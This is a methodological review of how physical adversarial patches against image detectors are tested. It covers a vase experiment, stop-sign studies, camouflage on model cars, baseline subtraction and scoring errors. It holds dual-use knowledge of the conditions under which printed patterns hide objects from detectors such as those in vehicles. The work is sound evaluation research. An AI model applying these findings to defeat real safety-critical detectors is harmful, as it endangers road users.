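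One test used six celebrity cut-outs, including Taylor Swift and Danny DeVito. The camera was 2 to 9 metres away, up to 45 degrees to either side, and up to 20 degrees above or below. Each patch's score was the detector's highest score in each frame, averaged over the frames. The controls were a black screen and a screen of random noise. The black screen is not a strict baseline because it still covers part of the cut-out. A run without the screen would have shown how much the screen itself affects the score.

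Bagley and colleagues designed their patches to keep their structure at long range, and these lowered the score more than the patch by Thys and colleagues at most distances. All the patches tended to weaken as the camera moved back, but with large spikes, and Bagley and colleagues called the performance "erratic". Differences in printing, pose and placement can't explain the spikes, because the test used a screen and cut-outs. Bagley and colleagues suspect losses in the imaging process and ambient light, even though they controlled the lighting. The spikes are a reason to space the distances closely, because results from only 3, 6 and 9 metres could easily be unrepresentative.

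A screen emits light while paper reflects it, so a patch on a screen stays bright in a dim room, and its colours don't depend on a printer's inks. Testing on a screen is therefore better for ranking patches than for predicting how well a printed one will work. Bagley and colleagues also tried two patches on real people, but they could match the poses only approximately and warn against comparing the scores frame by frame.

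### Testing from new views

An attacker computes a patch from a particular set of pictures, so a high score on the same views may show only that the computation worked. Eykholt and colleagues hand-cropped photographs to match the pictures they had used to compute the attack. With roughly random crops, the abstract-art stickers averaged 70% against the first classifier and 60% against the second, compared with 100% and 80% in the lab.

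*VIPA* (2026) describes an attack that projects a faint pattern of light onto an object so that a classifier mislabels it. The team photographed each object from 18 viewpoints to compute the pattern, then tested it from 20 new, random viewpoints. At each new viewpoint, they projected the patterns from all the competing methods in turn, so that every method was tested from the same views. In another experiment, they varied the number of viewpoints used to compute the pattern and again measured success from new ones.

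| Viewpoints used to compute the pattern | Success, any wrong label | Success, intended label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 68.5% | 20.7% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 29.4% |
| 12 | 82.8% | 38.9% |
| 18 | 90.9% | 51.5% |

A pattern computed from one viewpoint could look excellent when tested from that viewpoint, but it produced the intended label only about a tenth of the time from new viewpoints.

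New views can still be similar to one another. In one test, all 20 viewpoints were between 63 and 75 centimetres from the object, an envelope, so that test hardly covers changes in distance.

The test should also use different objects from those used to compute the attack. Shrestha and colleagues, for example, computed their decals on seven vehicle models and tested them on three others. An evaluator who makes several patches and keeps the best should choose it using scenes that are not in the final test.

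### Controlled scenes and natural ones

A controlled test makes it easier to work out why a detector missed an object, but it removes many of the conditions a patch would face in use. Schack and colleagues acknowledge that their indoor tests left out weather, outdoor light and movement, and a vase in front of a black board is an even simpler scene.

The volunteers who photographed patches in natural scenes for Braunegg and colleagues provided realistic variety, but the sizes and angles of the patches were unevenly distributed. If most of the photographs from wide angles also show small patches, a tester can't separate the effect of angle from the effect of size. *AdvScene* (2026) also points out that any finite set of photographs covers only some of the possible views, because the camera's path, the distance and the surroundings keep changing while the patch stays the same.

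Some control is possible without a laboratory. Kurakin and colleagues took their photographs by hand, without carefully controlling light, angle or distance, but they printed clean and altered images in pairs on the same sheet, so both versions appeared in the same photograph. Pairing keeps the comparison between clean and altered images fair, although it can't show which factor made an attack fail. A sensible compromise is to test in two stages, as Eykholt and colleagues did, first in the lab to find causes and then on the road to check that the attack still works outside.

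### Common faults

Even a well-planned test can go wrong in practice, and several of these studies report their own mishaps.

- Automatic exposure can differ between the clean and patched pictures. Shrestha and colleagues also tested printed decals on toy vehicles, and photographed each vehicle with and without its decal from the same position to keep the light and exposure alike. A decal much brighter than the vehicle could still shift an automatic setting. The exposure data that most cameras save with each picture will show whether this happened.
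- Patches, objects and cameras move. The *VIPA* team often had to restart an experiment after a slight movement of the object. Schack and colleagues ignored the label "dining table" because it came and went with small shifts of the camera. Marks on the table help, as does a photograph of the set-up before and after each run.
- A reprint may not match the original. In the end-to-end study, on average 99.34% of pixels differed between a digital patch and its printed version. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, and the results were about 46% less vivid than the colours they had requested. An evaluator should use one print throughout or treat the print as another factor.
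- A rebuilt scene may not match either. The *VIPA* team had dismantled its first five set-ups and could not fully rebuild them, so it used three new ones to study the number of viewpoints. With 18 viewpoints, the same method scored 74.9% on the old set-ups and 90.9% on the new ones (counting any wrong label).
- A control may be missing, or two patches may differ in more ways than the evaluator intended. An earlier version of the study by Shrestha and colleagues compared two decals that were supposed to differ only in their colours. They also differed in four other respects, including how long the computer had spent optimizing them.
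- Measurements can be wrong. Shrestha and colleagues put together a printed frame of position markers incorrectly, and noticed because its width was 0.55 times its height when it should have been square. They recovered the camera distances from the known lengths of the toy vehicles, which they could do only because they had a second way to measure them.

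## How the choice of scenes sets the reported rate

The vase experiment shows how much the choice of scenes can change a pooled success rate. The ImageNet (CxO) patch hid the vase in 69% of all frames. It would have scored 100% if Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero had filmed only the centre placement under the halogen bulb, and 22% if they had filmed only the right-hand placement under the LED bulb.

### The vase detections, scene by scene

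These are the number of times the detector found the vase in 500 frames from each scene condition. A lower number means the patch worked better.

| Placement | Light | Distance | No patch | White | ImageNet (O) | ImageNet (CxO) | Composite (CxO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Halogen | 1 in | 182 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 7 |
| Centre | Halogen | 5 in | 404 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 20 |
| Centre | Halogen | 10 in | 500 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
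| Centre | Halogen | 15 in | 298 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre | Halogen | 20 in | 499 | 0 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre | LED | 1 in | 0 | 500 | 500 | 955 | 419 |
| Centre | LED | 5 in | 500 | 500 | 500 | 391 | 500 |
| Centre | LED | 10 in | 500 | 456 | 500 | 0 | 27 |
| Centre | LED | 15 in | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre | LED | 20 in | 500 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Halogen | 1 in | 182 | 479 | 499 | 18 | 0 |
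| Right | Halogen | 5 in | 404 | 313 | 500 | 206 | 0 |
| Right | Halogen | 10 in | 500 | 1 | 302 | 0 | 206 |
| Right | Halogen | 15 in | 298 | 0 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Halogen | 20 in | 499 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | LED | 1 in | 0 | 500 | 500 | 457 | 2 |
| Right | LED | 5 in | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 247 |
| Right | LED | 10 in | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Right | LED | 15 in | 500 | 490 | 500 | 500 | 479 |
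| Right | LED | 20 in | 500 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The no-patch numbers for the right placement are the same as those for the centre. One cell holds 955 detections because the detector drew two vase boxes in nearly every frame, one on the upper part and one on the lower. In the rates below, that cell counts as 500 frames with a detection.

In 65 of the 80 cells with a patch, the detector found the vase in at least 95% of the 500 frames or in at most 5%. The frames from one scene are therefore almost equivalent to a single result, and the pooled rate is close to the share of scenes in which the patch worked.

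A small change of scene can make a patch that worked in every frame fail in almost all of them. At 15 inches under the LED bulb, Composite (CxO) hid the vase in every frame when placed at the centre, but in only 21 of 500 frames when placed slightly to the right.

### Which patch is better?

Each row below except the last combines frames from five distances, for a total of 2,500 frames per patch. The percentages are the share of frames in which the detector found no vase.

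| Scenes | No patch | White | ImageNet (O) | ImageNet (CxO) | Composite (CxO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, halogen | 25% | 60% | 57% | 100% | 99% |
| Centre, LED | 20% | 42% | 19% | 64% | 62% |
| Right, halogen | 25% | 68% | 47% | 91% | 92% |
| Right, LED | 20% | 16% | 20% | 22% | 51% |
| All 20 scenes | 22% | 46% | 36% | 69% | 76% |

Under the LED bulb, ImageNet (CxO) is slightly ahead of Composite (CxO) in the centre but far behind it on the right, where it did barely better than no patch. Its lead in the centre depends on how the tester handles the double boxes. Subtracting all 955 detections, instead of 500 frames, would cut its rate from 64% to 46%, well below the 62% for Composite (CxO).

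The ranking of the patches also changes with distance. At 5 inches, Composite (CxO) hid the vase in 62% of frames and ImageNet (CxO) in 45%. At 10 inches, Composite (CxO) scored 63% and ImageNet (CxO) 75%. At 20 inches, both scored 100%, ImageNet (O) scored 97%, and the white square scored 94%, up from 1% at 1 inch. A test at 20 inches alone would have rated all four highly, including the blank white square.

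Composite (CxO) hid the vase in more frames overall than ImageNet (CxO), but it did better in only six of the 20 scenes, did worse in five, and tied in nine. Its lead is 665 frames out of 10,000, and 455 of those come from one scene, the right placement at 1 inch under the LED bulb. The detector never found the bare vase at that distance under that bulb, so a patch had little to hide. Without the two 1-inch LED scenes, the rates are 78% and 77%.

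### Surprises in the table

A plain frequency count would give "no patch" a perfect score at 1 inch under the LED bulb, because the detector found the vase in none of the 500 frames. When Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero added the white square or ImageNet (O), the detector found the vase in every frame. They suggest that YOLOv2 performs poorly on objects that look very large, and that partly covering the vase somehow gave the detector enough context to recognize it.

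An earlier result fits the first part of that explanation. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* reports that a version of YOLO found the stop sign in 30% of ordinary road photographs, but in only 11% after the team cropped them to the sign. When the team printed the cropped signs and photographed the prints from half a metre away, with background around them, detection rose to 65%. The team concluded that the detector works better when an object has a contrasting background than when it fills the frame.

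Every patch did worse under the LED bulb than under the halogen, although the LED was brighter (450 lumens against 390) and Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero had predicted that the patches would work better under it. Composite (CxO) fell from 95% under the halogen bulb to 57% under the LED, and ImageNet (CxO) from 96% to 43%. The white square also fell, from 64% to 29%, so much of the change is probably unrelated to the adversarial patterns. From 5 inches outward, the detector found the bare vase in every LED frame but in only 85% of halogen frames. Better light seems to have helped it detect the vase, with or without a patch. The two bulbs may also have differed in colour, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of brightness.

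Under the halogen bulb, the detector found the bare vase in all 500 frames at 10 inches, 298 at 15 inches and 499 at 20 inches. A tester who skipped 15 inches would have missed this dip, and one who filmed only at that distance would have credited a useless patch with a 40% success rate. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero attribute such oddities to the camera and the model's training interacting with the scene, but offer no more specific cause.

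### Changing only the weights

A reported rate can also change with how the same scenes are weighted. In the 2017 road-sign study by Eykholt and colleagues, the graffiti stickers worked at 10 of the 15 lab positions, or 66.7%. That figure weights every position equally, but five of the positions are at 5 feet and only one each is at 25, 30 and 40 feet, so 5 feet counts five times as much as each of those longer distances.

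If each distance gets the same weight instead, the stickers average 83.8%. They score 20% at 5 feet, 66.7% at 10 feet and 100% at each of the other five distances. If each angle gets the same weight, they average 42.1%. They score 6 out of 7 head-on, 3 out of 4 at 15 degrees, 1 out of 2 at 30 degrees, and zero at 45 and 60 degrees.

The next table adds the abstract-art stickers that the team made for its second classifier, the one trained mostly on German signs.

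| Equal weight for each | Graffiti stickers | Abstract-art stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Distance | 83.8% | 85.2% |
| Angle | 42.1% | 70.0% |

The gap between the two attacks is 13 points, 1 point or 28 points, from the same 30 photographs. (They targeted different classifiers, so no version of the gap is a fair comparison of the stickers themselves.)

None of these weightings is obviously right. Equal weight per position makes the 5-foot group a third of the result because so many positions are at that distance. Equal weight per angle makes one photograph at 60 degrees count as much as seven head-on ones, which makes little sense for a car driving straight toward a sign. Equal weight per distance is closer to a steady approach, although the distances are unevenly spaced. An evaluator should choose the weights before seeing the results, because choosing them afterwards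 can double the score.

The end point of the range affects the reported rate in the same way. In another test from the same study, a sticker made a classifier label a coffee mug as a cash machine in 71.4% of photographs taken from 8 to 32 inches away. It worked in all eight photographs taken from up to 20 inches away and in two of the six taken from farther away. If the team had stopped at 20 inches, it would have reported 100%.

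### The stop-sign dispute of 2017

Much of the early argument over physical attacks was about which frames matter when a car approaches a stop sign. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* started it in July 2017. The team printed stop signs, some of them altered to fool YOLO, and photographed them. For one of the stronger attacks, 32% of the altered images that had worked digitally failed when printed and photographed from 0.5 metres, and 86% failed from 1.5 metres. The team argued that an altered sign would therefore fool a car over only a small part of its approach, and that a majority vote over recent frames would correct the mistake.

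The detection rates behind that result are less reassuring about the detector:

| Distance | Clean prints detected | Altered prints detected | Altered prints missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 65% | 29% | 71% |
| 1.5 m | 28% | 27% | 73% |

The alteration made a large difference at 0.5 metres and almost none at 1.5 metres, where the detector also missed most of the clean signs. A frequency count would give the attack about the same score at both distances. Distance didn't always weaken an attack. One set of signs, altered to fool a classifier, reduced detection from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. The team thought the coarser patterns on these signs were easier for the camera to pick up from farther away.

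About a week later, OpenAI published a reply, *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017). Athalye conceded that ordinary adversarial images are fragile, because enlarging one by 0.2% restored the correct label. But he showed that an early form of Expectation over Transformation could make an image fool a classifier across many sizes, rotations and positions. This answered the claim that no pattern could survive a change of view, but the reply covered only classifiers, so it left open whether a printed sign could fool a detector from a moving car.

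In October, Lu and colleagues found that ordinary detectors could still recognize the altered road signs. They acknowledged that a pattern might occasionally fool a detector under the right circumstances, but thought it would be much less of a problem than one that worked from most views.

In December 2017, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues described a video in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* in which YOLOv2 detected a stickered stop sign only when the camera was close to it. They argued that a car that first detects a sign from a few feet away probably can't brake in time. But counting how often the detector misses the sign still treats each of those late detections as a failure of the attack.

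The note gave no frame counts, but the fuller 2018 paper by Eykholt and colleagues did. Against YOLOv2, the poster and the stickers scored almost the same indoors (85.6% and 85.0%), but the poster scored higher outdoors (72.5% to 63.5%). The stickers did especially badly in frames that showed only part of the sign, which come at the end of the approach. Dropping those frames would raise the stickers' score. But the braking argument also applies to the rest of the video, which starts 30 feet from the sign. A car at 30 mph needs roughly 40 feet to stop even if it brakes at once, so at that speed every frame comes too late.

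Some of the sceptics had meanwhile fooled a detector themselves. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, covered a real stop sign with printed patterns and filmed it from a passing car. Only the most extreme of their three patterns worked well. These are the frames in which Faster R-CNN detected the brighter version of that sign, along with the results for an ordinary sign:

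| Background | Sign | Far | Medium | Near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | Altered | 0 of 17 | 1 of 11 | 0 of 7 |
| Trees | Ordinary | 11 of 17 | 11 of 11 | 7 of 7 |
| Sky | Altered | 0 of 28 | 0 of 13 | 22 of 24 |
| Sky | Ordinary | 0 of 24 | 2 of 13 | 18 of 24 |

Across both backgrounds combined, the detector missed the altered sign in 77 of 100 frames. The attack clearly worked when the sign was in front of trees. With sky behind the signs, the detector missed the altered sign in 66% of frames and the ordinary one in 67%, so these frames give no evidence that the pattern had any effect. The comparison puts the ordinary sign at a slight disadvantage because it was 20 inches wide and the altered one was 30.

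The trees are also a questionable setting. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) objected that the altered sign contrasted so little with its background that even a person would have trouble seeing it. They also criticized the December note by Eykholt and colleagues for offering only a short-range indoor video. They tested their own altered signs in drive-by videos and in indoor photographs taken from 5 to 40 feet. One sign led the detector to report a person in 87% of the indoor photographs. Those photographs followed the layout used in the 2017 road-sign study, so the 87% also gives extra weight to close views.

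By 2018 both camps had made signs that fooled a detector for part of an approach, but they had no shared rule for which part should count.

### Light, size and position in later tests

Schack and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing the scene can make a patch stronger against one object and weaker against another. In this part of the study, they placed a printed patch partly over each object and recorded the detector's average confidence in that object, so lower confidence means a stronger attack. The standard patch in the last two rows was 7 centimetres wide, or 11 centimetres for the tennis racket. Lux is a unit of illumination.

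| Condition | Person (a picture) | Tennis racket | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch, normal light | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 4 cm patch | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| 7 cm patch | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| 11 cm patch | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Standard patch, 6 lux | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Standard patch, 61 lux | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

At 7 centimetres, the patch hid the bottle almost completely but barely affected the racket. Brighter light helped the attack on the person but ruined the attack on the racket. Schack and colleagues could not fully explain this reversal and called for more tests. They do not report the confidence without a patch at each light level, so darkness itself may account for some of the low confidences at 6 lux.

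Angle and colour also affected the objects differently. A 30-degree tilt brought the detector's confidence in the racket back to 0.77, but the bottle stayed undetected at the same tilt. The patch hid the bottle under lamps from yellow to blue-green, but a slightly bluer lamp brought the confidence back to 0.50. The team also digitally inserted its main patch, which needn't touch the object, at different places in the picture. The patch stopped affecting the racket once it was about 400 pixels away.

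Lighting can also change how competing attacks rank. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) found this in *R-PGA* when they compared adversarial camouflage, which covers a whole vehicle. They put six printed patterns on a 1:24 scale model Audi and photographed each about 1,200 times, from all sides and at distances of 20 to 50 centimetres. The table gives the average precision of the detector YOLOv3, so a lower number again means a stronger attack.

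| Pattern | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| DTA | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| GRAC | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| GCAC | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| ACTIVE | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| R-PGA | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

In normal light, GCAC, RAUCA-E2E and ACTIVE are practically tied. In low light, GCAC loses most of its effect, and ACTIVE does better than the other two. A paper with results only from normal light could fairly have described GCAC as one of the best methods available. GCAC's average over the three lighting conditions, 0.56, is not close to its result in normal or low light.

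R-PGA, the team's own method, comes first in all three columns. It was built for this kind of test, as it simulates many kinds of light and concentrates on the views where the camouflage does worst. Unlike the vase, the plain car was about equally easy to detect in every light, so the changes in the table come from the camouflage patterns.

That steady baseline depends on the scenes. Lou and colleagues also ran a simulated test with six kinds of weather, distances of up to 20 metres and camera angles up to directly overhead. The same detector's average precision on the plain car was only 0.53 in that test. Another camouflage, FCA, lowered it by 0.03, to 0.50. Comparing that 0.50 with the model car's 0.91 would make the attack look powerful, but most of the difference comes from the change of scenes.

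## Subtracting the baseline

The simplest way to account for a baseline that changes between scenes is to subtract it. For the FCA camouflage that Lou and colleagues tested, this leaves an effect of only 0.03. In *Robustness Metrics for Real-World Adversarial Examples*, their first account of the vase experiment, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2019) applied the same idea to printed patches. They wanted a single value that accounted for both the noise between frames and the detector's performance with no patch in view.

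### Calculating the score

For a patch P and a set E of scene conditions, the difference score is

S(P, E) = (1/|E|) × Σ (f(∅, e) − f(P, e)) / 500

Here f(∅, e) is the number of vase detections in scene condition e with no patch, f(P, e) is the number with the patch, and 500 is the number of frames in each run. The sum is over all conditions in E, and |E| is the number of conditions. If the runs differ in length, the evaluator should divide each count by the number of frames in its run before subtracting, so that every scene has equal weight. In the earlier example of a patch tried in two rooms, the difference score is 0.5 however the frames are split between the rooms.

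This is the calculation for one scene condition, with the vase 5 inches away under the halogen bulb and the right-hand placement:

| | No patch | White | ImageNet (O) | ImageNet (CxO) | Composite (CxO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detections in 500 frames | 404 | 313 | 500 | 206 | 0 |
| Detections removed | 0 | 91 | −96 | 198 | 404 |
| Divided by 500 | 0 | 0.182 | −0.192 | 0.396 | 0.808 |

Composite (CxO) hid the vase in every frame, but it scores 0.808 instead of 1 because the detector had found the bare vase in only 404 frames.

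The overall scores are averages over all 20 scene conditions. The detector found the bare vase in 7,766 of 10,000 frames, counting the ten centre runs twice, as Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero did.

| Patch | Detections | Detections removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite (CxO) | 2,407 | 5,359 | 0.536 |
| ImageNet (CxO) | 3,527 | 4,239 | 0.424 |
| White paper | 5,359 | 2,407 | 0.241 |
| ImageNet (O) | 6,419 | 1,347 | 0.135 |

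All four scores match the published ones. (The same two numbers appear in the rows for Composite (CxO) and white paper, in reverse order. This is a coincidence, because the two detection counts happen to add up to 7,766.)

### Negative values

A negative value means the detector found the vase more often with the patch than without it. Fifteen of the 80 combinations of patch and scene have negative values, all with the vase at 1 or 5 inches.

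At 1 inch under the LED bulb, the detector never found the bare vase, so no patch can score above zero there. ImageNet (O) and the white paper both score −1.

Replacing negative values with zero would bias the scores upward. A patch with no effect will score slightly above zero in some scenes and slightly below in others by chance, and zeroing only the negative scores would make it look effective. The change would also raise Composite (CxO) to 0.578 and ImageNet (CxO) to 0.565, removing most of the gap between them.

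### When subtraction makes a difference

The average of the differences is the same as the difference between the averages. For these 20 scenes, the formula therefore reduces to

S = 0.777 − (detections with the patch / total frames)

The 0.777 is the same for every patch, so ranking the patches by score gives the same order as ranking them by raw detections. This holds for any group of patches that share the same scenes and baseline.

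Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero introduced the score after asking whether Composite (CxO) was really a better all-round patch than ImageNet (CxO), given that raw frequencies ignore the baseline. But subtracting the baseline can't change which of the two ranks higher. They also remarked that the white paper scores higher than ImageNet (O) on their metric, but its raw frequency is higher too, at 46% to 36%.

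Subtracting the baseline matters when the scenes differ. The clearest case is a scene with a poor baseline, such as 1 inch under the LED bulb, where "no patch" gets a perfect frequency count but a difference score of zero.

Subtracting the baseline can also change comparisons between distances or between studies. For the hiding attack in *Seeing isn't Believing*, subtracting the detector's misses on an ordinary sign leaves success rates of roughly 74% at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres. This reduces the attack's advantage at long range from 19 points to about 4. When two studies use different detectors or scenes, the subtraction removes the misses each detector would have made anyway, but it doesn't correct for differences in patch size, distance or the definition of success.

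### Weak attacks and weak detectors

A patch can't remove more detections than there were to begin with, so its highest possible score in any scene is the baseline detection rate. Over the 20 vase scenes, a patch that hid the vase in every frame would score 0.777. Under the halogen bulb alone, the limit is 0.753, and both CxO patches come close with 0.71 each.

A low score may therefore mean that either the patch or the detector was weak. In the 5-inch scene calculated above, ImageNet (CxO) scored 0.396 by removing about half of the 404 detections. At 1 inch, with the same bulb and the centre placement, it removed all 182 detections and scored 0.364, the highest score possible in that scene. The two scores are almost equal even though the patch left about half of the detections in place at 5 inches.

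Averaging over several scenes doesn't solve this problem. Suppose one laboratory had tested Composite (CxO) only at 1 and 15 inches, and another only at 10 and 20 inches:

| Distances | Frames with no detection | Difference score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 15 inches | 77% | 0.26 |
| 10 and 20 inches | 82% | 0.82 |

The frequency counts are close, but one score is three times the other, mainly because the detector found the bare vase in only 49% of frames at the first pair of distances. Subtracting the baseline correctly shows that the patch removed few detections there. But readers comparing two patches usually want to know how each would do against a detector that is working properly, and the subtraction doesn't show that.

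Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero ran into this problem at 15 inches, where all three adversarial patches scored lower than at 10 inches. They say in their slides that they can't tell whether the patches or poor model performance caused the drop in detections at that distance. The table does show that the lower scores come entirely from the baseline, since none of the patches allowed more detections at 15 inches than at 10, and two allowed fewer.

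The scores for Composite (CxO) are also easier to interpret under the LED bulb, where the detector found the bare vase in all 500 frames at 15 inches. Composite (CxO) scored 1.00 at the centre and 0.04 on the right. Under the halogen bulb, the detector found the bare vase in only 298 frames, and Composite (CxO) removed all of those detections at both placements, giving it the maximum score for that scene, 0.596. We can't tell whether it would also have hidden the vase in the other 202 frames if the detector had been able to find the bare vase in them.

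### Two errors in the inputs

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero describe the score as an average difference of detection probabilities. That would be correct if f were the number of frames with at least one detection, but they counted every detection. The scene with double boxes, where ImageNet (CxO) has 955 detections, therefore contributes (0 − 955)/500 = −1.91 to the average, although a difference between two probabilities can't be below −1.

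Capping the count at 500 raises the overall score of ImageNet (CxO) from 0.424 to 0.469. If no frame had more than two boxes, at least 478 frames must have had a box, so the true score is between 0.469 and 0.472. The lead of Composite (CxO) shrinks from 0.112 to about 0.065. A second box on the same vase might confuse a system that counts objects, but a hiding attack has already failed in that frame once the first box appears.

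The other error affects the baseline. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero used the baseline from the centre placement for the right-hand placement too, so half of the 20 differences compare a patched run with an unpatched run from a different set-up. The bare vase may have been easier or harder to detect on the right. This is a concern because the dip at 15 inches under the halogen bulb shows that a 5-inch move can change the baseline by 40 points.

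This error can't change the ranking either, because it would shift every patch's score by the same amount. If the detector's true rate for the bare vase in the right-hand scenes were 10 points lower on average, every overall score would fall by 0.05. But the borrowed baseline undermines any claim about placement. Composite (CxO) scores 0.58 at the centre and 0.49 on the right, but because the same baseline is subtracted from both, the 0.09 gap is just the gap in raw detections.

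### Changes that the score misses

The score depends only on whether the detector reports the vase, so a patch that nearly hides it scores the same as one that does nothing. ImageNet (O) scores zero in six of the LED scenes because the detector found the vase in all 500 frames with and without the patch.

To tell such scenes apart, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero compared the detector's confidence in the vase with and without the patch, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The three LED scenes closest to the baseline had values of 0.498 (right, 5 inches), 0.664 (centre, 5 inches) and 0.948 (right, 10 inches). In the last scene, the patch changed the confidences so much that the two distributions barely overlapped, but it never hid the vase.

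That doesn't mean it was close to succeeding, because the statistic has no sign and confidence could have gone up. For example, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero found that at 15 inches, in the frames where the detector found the vase, its average confidence was higher with Composite (CxO) than with no patch. An evaluator who uses this statistic should also report the average confidence in each condition.

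### White paper as a second baseline

To estimate what the printed pattern adds beyond covering part of the vase, the evaluator can subtract the patch's detections from those with the blank control instead of those with no patch. This is the same as subtracting the white paper's score from the patch's score:

| Patch | Score | Score beyond white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Composite (CxO) | 0.536 | 0.295 |
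| ImageNet (CxO), capped | 0.469 | 0.229 |
| ImageNet (O) | 0.135 | −0.106 |

Composite (CxO) keeps a little over half of its score. ImageNet (O) does worse than blank paper, although its difference score is positive. It beat the blank paper in one of the 20 scenes, tied in seven and lost in 12, though nearly half of its overall deficit comes from a single scene. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero had no explanation and said the result needed further investigation. The result is strange because they made the patch with the method of Thys and colleagues, who got their best results by lowering objectness alone.

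This comparison also avoids the borrowed baseline, since Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero filmed the white paper at both placements. But it doesn't rule out drift during a session, because they always put up the patches in the same order, with white paper first and Composite (CxO) last.

The two baselines lead to very different conclusions about where a patch works. Each row of the next table averages four scenes, and the last three columns give the score beyond white paper (capped for ImageNet (CxO)).

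| Distance | White paper, score | Composite (CxO), score | Composite (CxO) beyond white | ImageNet (CxO) beyond white | ImageNet (O) beyond white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in | −0.81 | −0.03 | 0.78 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| 5 in | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| 10 in | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.23 | −0.19 |
| 15 in | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| 20 in | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

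Compared with the bare vase, Composite (CxO) looks useless at 1 inch and perfect at 20, but compared with white paper, it has its largest effect at 1 inch and adds almost nothing from 15 inches outward. Both comparisons are correct. The bare vase is the right baseline for deciding whether to put up a patch at 1 inch, where the detector mostly missed the vase anyway, while white paper is the right one for judging whether the pattern itself affects the detector. At 1 inch, a white square made the vase detectable in 99% of frames, and a square of the same size with the Composite (CxO) pattern did not. Not every busy print has this effect, since ImageNet (O) is also a printed pattern and behaved just like the paper.

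The long-range scenes reveal little about the patterns. At 20 inches, the white paper hid the vase in 94% of frames, so no pattern could beat it by more than 0.06, and both CxO patches beat it by exactly 0.06. In eight scenes across the experiment, the detector found the vase behind white paper in at most one frame out of 500, so an adversarial patch could do worse than the paper but hardly better. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* warns that when a grey patch alone causes many failures, subtracting them may understate the effect of the adversarial pattern. Leaving out the four 20-inch scenes would raise the figure for Composite (CxO) from 0.295 to 0.354.

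### How much the blank control matters

The correction matters most for weak patches. In the digital test by Thys and colleagues, a patch of random noise lowered recall by 12.9 points, which gives an estimate of the effect of covering alone. Their best patch lowered recall by 73.5 points, which suggests that covering explains about a sixth of its effect. Another patch, which they optimized to lower only the class score, lowered recall by 22.4 points, and covering explains more than half of that by the same estimate.

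A patch also tends to be weaker against detectors other than the one used to compute it. Bagley and colleagues digitally tested the patch by Thys and colleagues on YOLOv2, its original target, and on YOLOv5x, a newer and larger model.

| Detector | Fall in average precision, random patch | Fall, adversarial patch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 7.8 | 75.0 | 67.3 |
| YOLOv5x | 11.6 | 19.4 | 7.8 |

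Subtracting the random patch's effect lowers the estimate of how much strength the attack kept against the newer detector from about a quarter to roughly an eighth.

The result also depends on which blank patch the tester chooses. Wu and colleagues digitally placed various controls on photographs of people and tested them on YOLOv2. Average precision fell 52.9 points, from 63.6 with no patch to 10.7 with their adversarial patch.

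| Control | Average precision | Fall due to the control | Further fall with the adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 52.0 | 11.6 | 41.3 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 15.6 | 37.3 |
| Part of a Seurat painting | 43.4 | 20.2 | 32.7 |

The estimated effect of the pattern ranges from 33 to 41 points depending on the control, which doesn't change the conclusion here. For a patch as weak as ImageNet (O), a similar change of control could determine whether the patch appears to work. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero tried only bright white paper, and a grey or random square might have given a different result.

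Like ImageNet (O), a patch that Wu and colleagues computed to hide horses did worse than a blank one. In another digital test, it lowered the detector's average precision on horses from 84.5 to 27.9, while a plain grey patch lowered it to 22.7. A patch that they had computed to hide people lowered the average precision on horses to 8.3.

### The same subtraction as "attack gain"

*AdvScene*, which tests patches in digital reconstructions of real scenes, uses the same subtraction under the name "attack gain". For a group of similar views B, such as all those within one range of distances and angles, the formula is

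AG(B) = ASR_adv(B) − ASR_benign(B)

ASR_adv is the attack success rate in views with the patch. ASR_benign is the share of views without the patch that meet the same definition of success. For a hiding attack, success means the detector doesn't find the object. If the detector finds the object in a share b of the clean views and a share p of the patched ones, the difference score for that group of views is (1 − p) − (1 − b), or b − p.

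*AdvScene* avoids both errors in the vase calculation. It scores each image as either a success or a failure, so an image with two boxes counts only once. It also renders every scene with and without the patch over the same range of views, so each view has its own baseline. It keeps the results for each group of views separate instead of combining them into one average.

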